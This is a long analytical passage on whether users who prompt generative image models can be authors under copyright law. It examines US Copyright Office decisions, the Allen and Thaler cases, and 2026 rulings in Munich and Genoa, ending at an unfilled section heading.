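American copyright officials have often described the user's lack of control as a lack of predictability. *Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations* (Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of predictability. The first, which the paper calls determinism, is that the same input always produces the same output. The second is that the output falls within what the user expected. A system can be predictable in one sense but not the other. With a fixed seed, it can produce the same unexpected picture every time, while a random process can produce varied outputs that all stay within what the user foresaw.

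Both senses appear in the US Copyright Office's 2023 decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic that Kristina Kashtanova made with Midjourney. The office wrote that a prompt carries "no guarantee" of any particular visual output, which is about determinism, and that users can't predict what Midjourney will create, which is about expectation. In its decision on a picture called *SURYAST*, the office used "predict" in a third sense. Ankit Sahni had given an AI painting app his own photograph, a Van Gogh painting as the style and a number for the strength of the style. The office wrote that the model, not the user, "predicts" the stylisation, which Huang and colleagues take to mean roughly that the model chose it.

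One proposal is that creative software should help users show what they controlled. It would save every prompt, sketch, result and abandoned branch, perhaps with cryptographic proof of their order. It would also record how much randomness the settings allowed and whether each output was likely or unlikely, and it might estimate how specific each prompt was. Before an operation with a large random element, it could ask the user to make the choice themselves or turn the randomness down.

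The history would be valuable evidence because it could show, for example, that Ines sketched the high horizon before any picture had one. The randomness statistics are less convincing. Huang and colleagues suggest that an artist who turns the randomness down, so that "draw a cat" always returns the most ordinary resting cat, has a better claim to creative control. But the artist still hasn't chosen the cat's pose, because turning the randomness down only makes the model repeat the same one.

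The steering experiments support this objection. When Vafa and colleagues let participants choose seeds as well as prompts, steering didn't improve significantly. Restricting a model to a few seeds did bring people closer to their goals, but only because the model could then make fewer different pictures. They note that anyone could perfectly steer a model with only one possible output. Control requires both a range of possible results and the ability to select the intended one, so repeatable success across different aims is a better sign of control than repeatable output.

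Whether the user expected the output is a better guide to control than whether the system is deterministic, but that test depends on how much the user expected in the first place. In *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI*, 15 people each took seven to ten pictures with a camera that combined each photograph with a spoken description and printed the result about a minute later. Another model first turned their words into keywords, so "I am hungry" became a list about delicious food.

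People who had a definite picture in mind were often disappointed. One said that the result was rarely better than what they had imagined, and found it jarring when the camera replaced the background. People with only a loose idea tended to enjoy the surprise. One said "I'm tired, heading home" in front of a staircase and got something like the inside of an underground train, which he accepted as an interpretation of his words. The participants also disagreed about how much they had contributed to the pictures. One called herself the creator because she had chosen the style and the prompt, while another thought the AI had done everything except the prompting, although both had gone through the same steps.

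The researchers built the camera to provoke discussion, using an old image model and giving users no way to revise the pictures, so users' disappointment doesn't show what current tools can do. The study does suggest that satisfaction is poor evidence of control. Someone with no particular expectations can be pleased with almost any picture, yet may have influenced it less than someone who wanted a specific result and didn't get it. A record of what users expected would therefore be useful only if it was detailed enough to show when the picture didn't match.

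### Does random sampling break the link to the user?

In *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, the legal scholar Elmahjub (2025) argues that no amount of prompting makes a user the author of a generated picture. A generative model produces its output by sampling from probabilities, which in Elmahjub's view breaks the causal link between the person's intention and the work's form. A prompt only sets the starting conditions of a random process, so "Seascape, Turner style" could produce endlessly many different pictures. A painter's brush, by contrast, never finishes the picture through statistical inferences of its own. Elmahjub would protect what a person adds or edits and leave the raw output free for everyone to use.

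This is a fair description of a single prompt, and the results on rewording suggest that it is roughly right for many prompts in a row. But whether the link holds depends on how much the instructions leave open, not on randomness. A user can remove the randomness by fixing the seed, and the heron's neck will still bend in a way they didn't decide. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) reports that repeating the same repair of a damaged photograph usually gave stable results, with more variation in difficult cases. The model sampled every time, but the photograph and the instruction usually left little open.

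Randomness also does little to weaken the link between the user's intention and the result if the user can correct what it produces and keep the corrections. In the ten-feature example, each revision is a coin toss, but the user still gets all ten features they wanted, and could have got the opposite ten in about the same number of attempts. Their intention therefore explains the finished picture's features. In principle this is also true of someone who redraws the whole picture 1,024 times, but with thirty features that person would in practice never finish.

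Elmahjub could reply that each revision is also raw output. His example of human editing is work in Photoshop, and it is unclear how he would classify a correction that a user marks by hand and a model fills in. His argument does apply to whatever the user never checked or settled. If the tool re-renders the whole picture each time, the argument also applies to settled features that have since changed without the user noticing. So the link can hold for one feature of a picture and fail for another.

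## Why does the US Copyright Office say that prompts alone do not make an author?

Since 2023, the US Copyright Office has handled AI-assisted works by registering the parts a person created and leaving out the rest. Authors don't have to register a work to own the copyright, but a certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so it has had to decide far more often than any court how much of a picture came from the person who prompted it.

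### From *Zarya of the Dawn* to *Thaler*

Kristina Kashtanova registered the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* without telling the U.S. Copyright Office that Midjourney had made its pictures. When the Office found out, it started proceedings to cancel the registration. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief filed in a later lawsuit, says Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In 2023 the Office issued a new certificate that covered the comic's text and how Kashtanova had selected the pictures and arranged them with the text, but not the pictures themselves. The Office accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures could count as authorship.

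The appeals courts have so far decided only a simpler case, in which Stephen Thaler named his computer system, the Creativity Machine, as the author of a picture. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Office's refusal to register the picture. The judges pointed to parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's widow or widower can exercise some of the rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

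Thaler also argued in court that he himself was the author, because he had built and used the machine. The judges did not consider this because he had not properly raised it with the Office. *Thaler* therefore rules out copyright for someone who credits the machine alone, but leaves open how much a person has to do to be the author. The law firm Faegre Drinker suggests in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) that Jason Allen's lawsuit over his Midjourney picture may provide guidance on that question.

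### Prompts as instructions

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that existing law was adequate and that examiners and courts should look at each work individually. *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the kinds of human contribution the Office considered: prompts, a person's own creative material that is still perceptible in the output, and a person's changes to the output or arrangement of it. The last two can support a claim to authorship. For example, Ines, who drew a sketch for her poster and had the model follow it, could claim whatever creative part of the sketch is still visible in the result. Prompts can't support a claim by themselves, at least with the technology generally available at the time.

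The Office reasons that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas" (quoted in Sookman 2025, *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*). A long prompt may describe what the user wants in detail, but the user still doesn't control how the system turns the description into a picture. The Office gave the example of a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included these things, but the model determined the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, and added clothes under the robe and an incongruous human hand (Copyright Alliance, *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*).

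The Office says that revising a prompt and trying again does not make the user an author. In a passage that the National Law Review quotes, it compares this to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no control over the process. The steering experiments by Vafa and colleagues partly support this comparison, since extra attempts could explain much of the apparent improvement.

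But a prompt's wording does affect the output, so the dice comparison fits best when the wording barely changes, as with Marek's prompts.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen's picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. That September he applied to register it, named himself as the only author and didn't mention AI. But the picture had received national press coverage, and the examiner asked him how he had used Midjourney and what his prompts were.

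Allen refused to hand over the prompts. He said revealing them might be like explaining a magic trick, which makes it seem less impressive. He would only describe the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, type of scene, tone, use of colour, composition, and style or era.

He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four pictures. He used its "variations" feature to get four more pictures similar to one he had chosen, and eventually accepted one. He then enlarged it, used Photoshop to correct flaws and improve details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

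The examiner thought that Allen had added some creative work to the Midjourney picture. The Office would have considered registering those additions if Allen had disclaimed the rest in a brief statement on the application form. Allen declined because he wanted the copyright in the whole picture. He twice asked the Office to reconsider, lost for the second time in September 2023, and sued a year later.

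The lawsuit is therefore mainly about the picture as Midjourney generated it. The Office disputes that the picture's creative features came from Allen. It doesn't dispute that the picture is creative, and says it never found otherwise. It also agrees with Allen that an author may use a machine and need not physically make the work.

### The Office's case against him

The Office argues that Allen contributed ideas, and it cites disputes between people to show that contributing ideas does not make someone an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The courts held that neither was an author of the result.

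The brief also describes *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, which had the opposite outcome. A man had assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in specific detail as it combined them. The court held that he could be the author because the printers only had to transcribe what he had already decided. The same distinction separates an artist who dictates every stroke from a patron who orders a picture of a heron. A prompt that asks for soft light, muted colours and a calm mood leaves too much open to count as dictation.

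Some of the Office's best evidence that prompts alone give users too little control over the output comes from Midjourney's own instructions. Midjourney advised users to keep prompts short and simple, and warned that someone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake and that "anything you leave out will be randomized". In one example from the record, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four rabbits, several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that the Office thought looked unhappy. In another, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve owl-shaped jugs with different outlines, eyes and shades of green.

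Some of this evidence is weak. The cake example reflects a fault in an old model, and newer ones follow instructions better. A one-line prompt for a jug doesn't show what a persistent user could achieve in 624 attempts. But if the same prompt produces twelve different jugs, it did not determine which one the user got, and that is the Office's main point.

Allen's secrecy made it harder for him to answer the Office. With his final prompt and the same version of Midjourney, he could have generated fifty more pictures and shown which features recurred. If the robed figures had stood in the same positions in most of them, he would have had good evidence that his words put them there. The Office is surely right that no written description could have covered everything in so complex a picture, but a person can be the author of some features without having determined them all.

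The Office next argues that effort is irrelevant. This is well-established law, and the brief could quote *Mannion* and *Meshwerks*, two decisions Allen had relied on, to support it. But the Office also treats Allen's 624 prompts as evidence against him, reasoning that someone who controlled the picture would not have to keep trying until they got one they found acceptable.

The number of attempts doesn't by itself show that Allen lacked control over the pictures. A novelist with high standards may rewrite an opening page fifty times and still control her sentences. The test is whether the person's changes bring later attempts closer to what they want. If Allen's 600th set of pictures was reliably closer to what he wanted than his 60th, the number of attempts would show persistence and some skill. The Office is right if the sets were about equally far off until one happened to please him.

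### Does the law ask for control at all?

The law professor Edward Lee argues in *Prompting Progress* (2024) that the Office applies the wrong test. In Lee's view, nothing in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or the Supreme Court's decisions requires authors to predict the result, dictate its details or keep chance out of the process, and courts have accepted accidental creations. Lee would require only that a person contribute a minimal amount of creativity, and selecting or arranging elements that nobody owns can be enough. Lee thinks many prompted works, though not all, would pass this test, and that a work made autonomously by a machine would fail. Lee also filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

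Lee also points out that the Constitution mentions authors and inventors in the same clause, and that inventors may work by trial and error. The comparison may not help Allen much, because American patent law generally requires an inventor to have formed a definite idea of the complete invention, even if the inventor reached it by accident. A user who says only "a stately scene in a Renaissance style" hasn't formed a comparably definite idea of a picture.

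Allen and the Copyright Office disagree less about chance than they seem to. Allen argued that copyright has long protected lucky results, and the Office replied that randomness does not bar registration. The Office treats the differences between pictures from the same prompt as evidence of how much of the result Midjourney determined. This argument is better than Elmahjub's because it would still apply if the user fixed the seed.

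The Office adds that even a photographer doesn't own everything in a photograph. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, a photographer had photographed a father carrying his daughter piggyback in front of a church. The court found that his copyright didn't cover their pose, their clothes, or the church against a bright blue sky. The Office wants to place similar limits on Allen.

The Office's rules explain why Allen must disclaim the Midjourney material when photographers don't have to disclaim the church, a difference he could object to. Applicants need not disclaim material that is obviously not theirs, and a photographer obviously didn't build the church. But viewers of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* can't tell which parts came from Midjourney and which from Photoshop, so without a disclaimer the certificate would suggest that Allen had made them all.

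Both sides rely on *Sarony*, in which the Supreme Court protected photographs that represent their author's "original intellectual conceptions". The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* reports Allen's argument that he had a picture in mind and that his prompts were deliberate steps towards it, not random attempts. The Office replies that the Court also considered how Sarony gave his conception visible form, which he did by staging the scene. It concludes that an author must "conceive and execute" the expressive parts of a work.

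The Office is right about *Sarony*, though "execute" is too strong if it excludes the mapmaker who left the printing to others. Allen's account doesn't include a step at which he decided how a particular part of the picture would look. He never claimed to have specified the number of figures, the colour of a dress or the position of a light. He may have imagined all of these and waited until Midjourney produced a match. In that case he resembles someone who searches the shops for a coat she has already pictured in detail. She didn't design the coat, though she can say exactly why she bought it.

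Lee could say that Allen did select elements, since he chose and combined the scene, the period and the mood. But it is hard to see what a copyright based on this choice would cover. Covering the combination would protect an idea, because it would stop other people from making quite different pictures with the same scene, period and mood. If the copyright covered only the exact picture, it would mostly protect details that Midjourney supplied. Lee's test works best where the user arranged identifiable parts of the picture, because the copyright can then cover that arrangement.

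Lee also objects on practical grounds that the Office's policy mainly disadvantages Americans, because foreign works are exempt from the registration requirement. That may be a reason to change the policy, but it doesn't show who made the picture.

Allen also argued that an author can adopt a result they did not intend. The Office answered partly by citing his concession that choosing one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

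### Tools that can revise

In footnote 7 of the brief, the Office limits its argument by saying that the case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit pictures step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record showed that, in the version of Midjourney Allen used, his first 623 prompts had influenced how the system processed the 624th. The Office says he could only accept the whole picture at each stage or reject it and try again.

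This describes redrawing, and it is probably right about the model's memory for most of Allen's prompts. But Allen may well have learned from the failures which words to use, so the earlier prompts could have affected the last one through him. He told the court that he had "refined this idea over 600 times to engineer the prompt" (the Office italicised "idea" and treated it as an admission).

The footnote also doesn't quite fit the Office's own description of Allen's method. The variations feature makes new pictures that resemble the chosen one in style and composition, so his choice of a picture shaped the ones that followed. The Office doesn't say how often he used the feature. If he used it once, near the end, his choice among the variations determined very little of the final picture, but "accept or reject" would be a poor description if he had made variations of variations over hundreds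 of rounds.

The footnote matters much more with current tools. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the best system of 2026 usually kept most of a picture intact through several revisions. A user who types "move the heron to the left edge" and then "remove the moon" can expect the heron to stay on the left, even though they used only prompts. The Office's claim that users must take or leave the entire picture is no longer true of these tools.

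However, the Office's commissioning argument doesn't depend on that claim. The woman in *Payday* could presumably have asked the programmers for changes and seen them made, but the Office says that even detailed suggestions do not make someone an author. So under this argument, a user might have real control over a picture and still have contributed only instructions.

The map case suggests a way to decide between these arguments. Instructions can count toward authorship when they leave little for the person or machine carrying them out to decide. "Move the heron to the left edge" nearly settles where the bird stands, while "make the water more sombre" leaves most of the water's appearance open. Examiners would then have to check what each correction determined, which is more work than asking whether the user did anything besides prompt.

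The 2025 report had already accepted that tools for marking and regenerating part of a picture can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, and that the result may be protected. *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (2025), a post on Lee's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, calls the Office's contrast between these tools and "prompts alone" false, because people who regenerate a region also type prompts.

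Lee is right that the words may be identical in both cases, but only regenerating a region leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The Office has drawn the line in roughly the right place, but "prompts alone" is a misleading name for what it excludes, and will become more misleading as people no longer need to mark the region by hand.

### A slice of cheese

On 30 January 2025, the day after publishing its report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, had made it with the company's software to test the limits of the law. He started with a generated picture and produced about 35 elements by inpainting, which meant marking areas of the picture, having the model fill each one again and choosing among the results. No person drew or photographed any part of the picture.

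The Office had first refused the application for lack of human authorship. Invoke then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work. In a letter quoted in Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*, the Office accepted that there was enough human authorship "in the selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". Invoke (2025) had claimed only this, not the individual pieces the model had filled in. The registration names the company as author because American law treats an employer as the author of what employees create as part of their jobs.

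*U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) compares this kind of protection to the protection for a compilation. The editor of an anthology can own the choice and order of the poems without owning any of them. Similarly, Invoke may be able to stop someone from copying how the picture is put together, but not from using one of the picture's generated pieces elsewhere.

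This means that the placement of the cheese on top of the head is human art but the cheese itself is not. A reader of Lee's blog found that absurd, but the same distinction applies to collage. An artist who cuts a slice of cheese out of an old magazine has no claim to the photograph of it.

*Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) raises a different doubt by putting the first generated picture next to the registered one and suggesting that people might see little difference. The changes had taken about ten minutes, but that should not weaken Keirsey's claim if effort is irrelevant to Allen's. The small difference matters more. It need not rule out authorship, but the less Keirsey changed, the less his copyright can cover.

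Keirsey had a stronger case than Allen because he could show how particular decisions had each changed the picture, and because he claimed less. The organiser of the jazz evening only replaced an extra leg with water, which is probably too small a change to support a similar claim to the heron picture.

By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material, and a year later it put the number in the thousands. These registrations cover what people added, changed or arranged, which in some cases may be only the text around a picture. The figures therefore don't show that thousands of people have secured copyright through prompts alone.

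### What the Colorado court can decide

Allen's case is before Judge William Martínez in the federal district court in Colorado. Allen asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in August 2025, and the Office asked for the same in January 2026. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but no ruling had been reported by early December.

The judge is reviewing a government agency's decision, not deciding afresh who made the picture. He has to interpret the Copyright Act independently, but he can set aside the Office's findings of fact only if substantial evidence does not support them. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court should order it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

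The Office could win on the narrow ground that it had reasonable evidence about what Midjourney let users control in 2022. That ruling would have little bearing on someone who revises a picture with 2026 tools. If the judge accepted Lee's view that a minimal creative selection is enough for authorship, however the user made it, the Office would have to change how it examines all kinds of prompted works.

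## Why did German and Italian courts reject users who had prompted repeatedly?

The US Copyright Office holds that prompts alone cannot make someone an author. Courts in the European Union ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and in principle a good enough prompt could help to show that. In 2023, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Municipal Court in Prague rejected an early attempt, ruling that only a natural person can be an author and that copyright does not cover a picture generated from a general prompt. That left open whether users with more specific prompts, or a long series of them, could succeed. In 2026, courts in Munich and Genoa ruled against users who had prompted the system several times.

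### Three logos in Munich

A man in Germany used a generative AI system to make three logos for his personal website. He had been arguing with an acquaintance about whether copyright covers AI-generated pictures, and he told the acquaintance about the logos and warned him that using them would lead to a lawsuit. The acquaintance copied them onto his own site and ignored a letter asking him to remove them, so the man sued. The court suspected that the two partly wanted a legal opinion, but it couldn't show that this was their only aim, so it heard the case.

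The Munich local court dismissed the claim on 13 February 2026, in case 142 C 9786/25. It published the judgment as *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (AG München, 2026), meaning "copyright protection of products made with generative AI".

The claimant argued that the system was a tool and that the logos carried out a design he already had in his head. He had either carefully prepared and tested one prompt or revised the results repeatedly. He compared the revising to the work of a sculptor, who checks the statue at each stage against what he has in mind and corrects it if it doesn't match. The defendant replied that the claimant was more like a client who orders a picture, because he had supplied ideas and the system had chosen and combined the visual elements in ways even its developers could not predict in detail.

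The court accepted that a person can exert creative influence through successive prompts, but it required the user's input to shape the output in an objective and clearly identifiable way. In its view, this happens only when the creative elements in the prompts "dominate" the output so far that the whole object counts as the user's own original creation. General instructions that leave the result open don't meet this standard, even if there are many of them and they gradually change the picture. Choosing one result from several isn't enough by itself either. The court did not rely on the system being unpredictable. The claimant had to prove his authorship, and paying for the premium version of the software didn't help him do so.

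He had given the court his prompts, so it could apply this test to each logo in turn.

The first logo showed a laptop with a book floating in front of the screen, marked with a section sign (§). The two-line prompt asked for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website where people can read legal texts. The court found no creative decisions in the prompt. Judging by the court's description of it, even the laptop and the floating book may have come from the model.

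For the second logo, an envelope in front of a building with columns, the claimant had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt. He asked for a design that was "modern, minimal, and distinctly original". To represent alerts, he suggested waves, rays, concentric circles and several other shapes, and left the choice to the system. He specified one colour exactly but allowed others: "deep navy (#003366) and others if you deem them a good fit". The court compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer. Much of the prompt's length came from listing alternatives, which left more of the design up to the model.

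The third logo, a handshake with a ringing bell, is the hardest case of the three. The claimant wanted it for an app that tells people about jobs. He asked the system to make the two shapes into "something unique and creative, intermix them!", chose one of four proposals, and then requested revisions. Some corrected mistakes, such as "those finger must be white skinned, please". Others changed the design. To represent diversity, he asked for darker skin on the hand in a suit sleeve and lighter skin on the hand without one. He also asked for the lighter hand to be more feminine, both hands to be "a bit more filigree", and the bell to "look more artistic".

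The court described most of this as craft. It thought the claimant had at most made small changes to features the system had already shaped, and had left the artistic decisions to the system.

### Which revision would have passed?

The judgment contains no example of a prompt that would have been good enough. But the main creative problem in the third logo was how to join a handshake to a bell, and the claimant left that to the model when he wrote "intermix them".

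He could instead have asked for two forearms that rise from the lower corners and curve inwards to form the sides of the bell, with the clasped hands at the top as its crown. If the model had done this, his decision would have been visible in the finished logo. He could then have built on it, for example by asking for the clapper to hang from one of the little fingers. The model would still have drawn the knuckles and set the thickness of the lines, but the logo's most distinctive feature would have come from him. A rough sketch of the same design would have been better evidence, because it would also have fixed the curve of the arms.

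The comparison with a sculptor fails over the same kind of decision. A sculptor who wants a hand to look finer has to decide where to remove stone, but asking for "a bit more filigree" leaves the equivalent decision to the system. The claimant did check each stage and ask for corrections, as a sculptor might, and his decisions could accumulate like cuts in stone if the system kept whatever he hadn't asked it to change.

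In *Skating between human magic and machine*, a commentary for the copyright blog IPKat, Jenkins (2026) thinks the parties almost certainly designed this range of prompts as a test. If they did, they left out the most useful case, a logo whose prompts described its form. So the judgment is good evidence that long prompts and repeated prompting don't make a user an author, but much weaker evidence about whether a precise series of instructions could.

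### Must a photographer dominate the photograph?

Jenkins also doubts that EU law allows such a strict test. In *Cofemel*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same standard of originality applies to every kind of work, with no extra criteria. In *Painer*, it accepted that even a simple portrait photograph can meet this standard. German law also protects works of modest creativity, which German lawyers call "small change", including applied art such as logos.

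The Munich court may have gone further than this, depending on what it meant by "dominate". If it meant that most of the picture's form has to come from the user, many photographs would fail a comparable test, including the phone picture of an arrest. It may have meant only that the features that make the output original have to come from the user, which is no stricter than the standard a photographer has to meet.

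The court refers to the object "as a whole", which favours the strict reading. In its summary of EU law, however, it says that only "elements" expressing the author's creation can count as a work, which suggests looking at each element separately. The claimant had asked the court to stop the defendant from publishing the logos "or parts of them". The court could have considered whether some part of the third logo was his, as the US Copyright Office did with the American cheese picture. The first two logos would probably have failed on either reading.

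Jenkins also objects to how the Munich court approached proof. Courts normally infer creative choices from the finished work, but the Munich court wanted to see how the claimant had worked. The Court of Justice emphasised the form of the work in *Levola Hengelo*, although in the more recent *Mio/Konektra* it told national courts to seek out and identify the creative choices.

The Munich court's reasoning seems stronger on this point. An intricate ink drawing is evidence that a person decided on its details, because a person normally has to draw them. An intricate generated picture may have come from two lines of text, so its appearance reveals little about who decided what. Asking for the prompts is therefore sensible, and it doesn't require a higher standard of originality. But it gives users a reason to hide that they used AI, because a court that mistakes a generated picture for a drawing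 may assume that a person made the choices.

### Correcting a hand and adjusting a light

The court's distinction between craft and creation is harder to defend. Under *Painer*, lighting is one of the choices that can make a portrait original. Yet moving a lamp is a technical job, and photographers often do it to correct a fault, such as a shadow across the sitter's eye. A court that treated every technical correction as craft would have to ignore much of what photographers do in a studio.

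Some of the claimant's requests were only corrections. When he complained about the colour of the fingers, he was presumably restoring something he had already asked for, and asking to replace a broken image decides nothing about how it should look. But he also decided which hand would wear the suit and what colour each hand would be. Napoleon Sarony got credit for choosing Oscar Wilde's costume, and putting the darker hand in the suit sleeve is the same kind of choice. In a logo about jobs, it also has a meaning. The court conceded that the instruction was detailed but found no free and creative influence in it, and gave little explanation beyond saying that the system had shaped these features first.

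The court had a better reason available. Two hands of different colours are a familiar symbol of diversity, and copyright leaves that idea free for everyone to use. The instruction also determined very little of the form, far less than moving a lamp does. The claimant picked from a few obvious options and left the outline of both hands to the model. His choice was slightly creative, but not enough to support a claim to the whole logo.

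A local court's ruling doesn't bind other German courts, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether prompting can make someone an author. The first generative AI case to reach it concerns press articles and Google's Gemini chatbot (Help Consumatori, *Google Gemini e gli articoli giornalistici*, 2026). Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, has given an opinion on publishers' rights, and il Giornale expected the judgment some months after November 2026 (*Così l'AI viola il copyright degli editori*, 2026). The judgment is unlikely to settle what a user must contribute to be an author.

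### Fifteen minutes in Genoa

Italy amended the first article of its copyright statute through Law 132 of 2025. The article now covers works created "with the aid of AI tools", but only if they are "the result of the author's intellectual work" (translation from Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026).

Much depends on the word "aid". The lawyer Serpieri (2025) explains it through Daniel Druet's claim to Maurizio Cattelan's wax figures, which a Paris appeals court rejected in 2024. On Serpieri's account, a helper who merely follows the author's directions doesn't displace the author, and Cattelan's directions concerned how to stage and position the sculptures in the exhibition. This makes Druet's defeat less puzzling, since it suggests that Cattelan contributed the staging and not the modelling of the wax. This account is less encouraging for people who prompt, because an image model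 does much more than follow directions. Another Italian lawyer, Cristiano Bacchini, told Il Sole 24 Ore that the law protects a work if AI assisted the person but not if it replaced their ingenuity. Those two cases are clear, but a user who wrote six short prompts could be close to either.

Italian courts had already protected one picture made with software by copyright. The architect Chiara Biancheri used a program called Apophysis to generate an image of a flower from repeating shapes, and sued the broadcaster RAI for using it to promote the Sanremo song festival. Italy's highest court upheld her win in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Does Italian Supreme Court’s copyright decision for “floral fractal” image signal approach* (2023). Taylor Wessing writes that the court could attribute essential parts of the design to her although an algorithm had drawn it.

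The people behind some "Italian brainrot" characters had less success. These absurd AI-generated creatures with Italian-sounding names, such as a cappuccino in a tutu called Ballerina Cappuccina, became very popular with children in 2025. A French rights-management company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil, asked the court in Genoa for an urgent order to stop a line of trading cards, figures, sticker albums and magazines. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*, from the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026), describes the outcome and relies on the trade site PPC Land for much of what the order contains.

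On 6 November 2026 the judge refused the claimants' request because they hadn't shown that they probably held a copyright. Their main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character, which lasted about 14 minutes and contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the user had discarded. The judge thought the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence but did not indicate the kind of authorship the law requires. An unsigned list of characters and an unproven description of the creative process didn't strengthen their case. The claimants also have to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees.

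The order is interim, so the claimants can still try to prove authorship at a full trial, for which they have also reserved a claim of unfair competition. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l’AI*, draws the practical lesson that creators must be able to prove their authorship. That fits the order well, since a record reconstructed for a lawsuit is much weaker evidence than one made during the work.

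The order also remarks that the session took "only 15 minutes", which would be a poor reason to deny authorship. The Munich court refused to reward the claimant for the time he had spent on his long prompt, and by the same principle, working fast shouldn't count against anyone. At most, such a short session suggests that there wasn't much time to make decisions.

The content of the prompts is more informative. The published order leaves out the companies' names, but the case appears to concern Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a face and human limbs who holds a baseball bat. The Indonesian creator, the French company and the length of the session all match. Central Florida Public Media's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, an Indonesian who works under the name Noxa, made the figure in 15 minutes with seven prompts.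 It is a *kentongan*, a drum that people in Indonesia strike during Ramadan to wake their neighbours for the meal before dawn, and "tung tung" is its sound.

GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* (2026) quotes several of the prompts from a trademark filing. Indrastata began with "draw a pentungan sahur with a face and legs", and later tried "a patrol pentungan with a single human leg". The finished character has two legs, so either the model's output didn't match that prompt or he kept a different picture. None of the quoted prompts describes the character's facial expression, pose or limb proportions. ChatGPT may also have rewritten his prompts before they reached the image model.

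Indrastata deserves credit for the funny and original idea of a drum with a face and legs that wakes people up. But judging by the prompts made public, he seems to have contributed little of the character's form, so the Genoa judge was probably right to refuse an urgent order. Any rhyme or story he wrote for the character should be considered separately, as the text of *Zarya of the Dawn* was.

### The same character in California

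The French company that represents Indrastata, Mementum Lab, is also in a lawsuit in California. It had asked the makers of *Steal a Brainrot*, a very popular game on the platform Roblox, to negotiate a licence for Tung Tung Sahur. Do Big Studios, the company behind the game, went to court instead, in November 2025, arguing that nobody owns the character because AI made it. (GamesBeat names the company that sued as Spyder Games.)

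Steven Stein, a lawyer for Mementum, says that a drawing he made in 30 seconds could have copyright, so it shouldn't matter that the character took little effort. He is right about effort, but every line in a 30-second drawing comes from the person holding the pencil, and Mementum would have to point to some other human contribution instead. Stein also says that Indrastata went through "numerous iterations, experiments, selections, refinements", which is hard to assess without seeing the rejected pictures. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the character might qualify for copyright in the United States because the standard of originality is low, though he won't predict how many prompts that would take.

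Mementum has tried to keep the court from deciding that question. In April 2026 it brought a counterclaim for trademark infringement. In June it promised not to sue for copyright infringement over specified uses of the characters, then asked the judge to drop the copyright dispute as moot. Aaron Moss, a lawyer for the game's makers, says Mementum doesn't want a ruling that would ruin its business. Stein says the company believes it has a US copyright but never wanted to fight about it.

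Trademark law suits Mementum because it concerns who uses a sign in trade, not who created it. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, has already licensed the character from the company. Taylor Wessing similarly advises that people with unprotected AI logos may be able to register them as trademarks or designs, however the logos were made. McKenna considers the tactic a misuse of trademark law when it is used to avoid the hard questions in copyright. Moss objects more specifically that a trademark owner has to control the quality of licensed products, while Mementum licensed the character to games that were already using it.

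The judge let both sides amend their claims in July and set a hearing for 23 September on which claims could go ahead. In October, *This weird legal case could change how we think of copyright forever* (May, 2026) still described the case as one that might change the law. If the judge accepts Mementum's promise not to sue, the case could end without a decision on whether Indrastata is the character's author.

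## Where has the law accepted the user as author?

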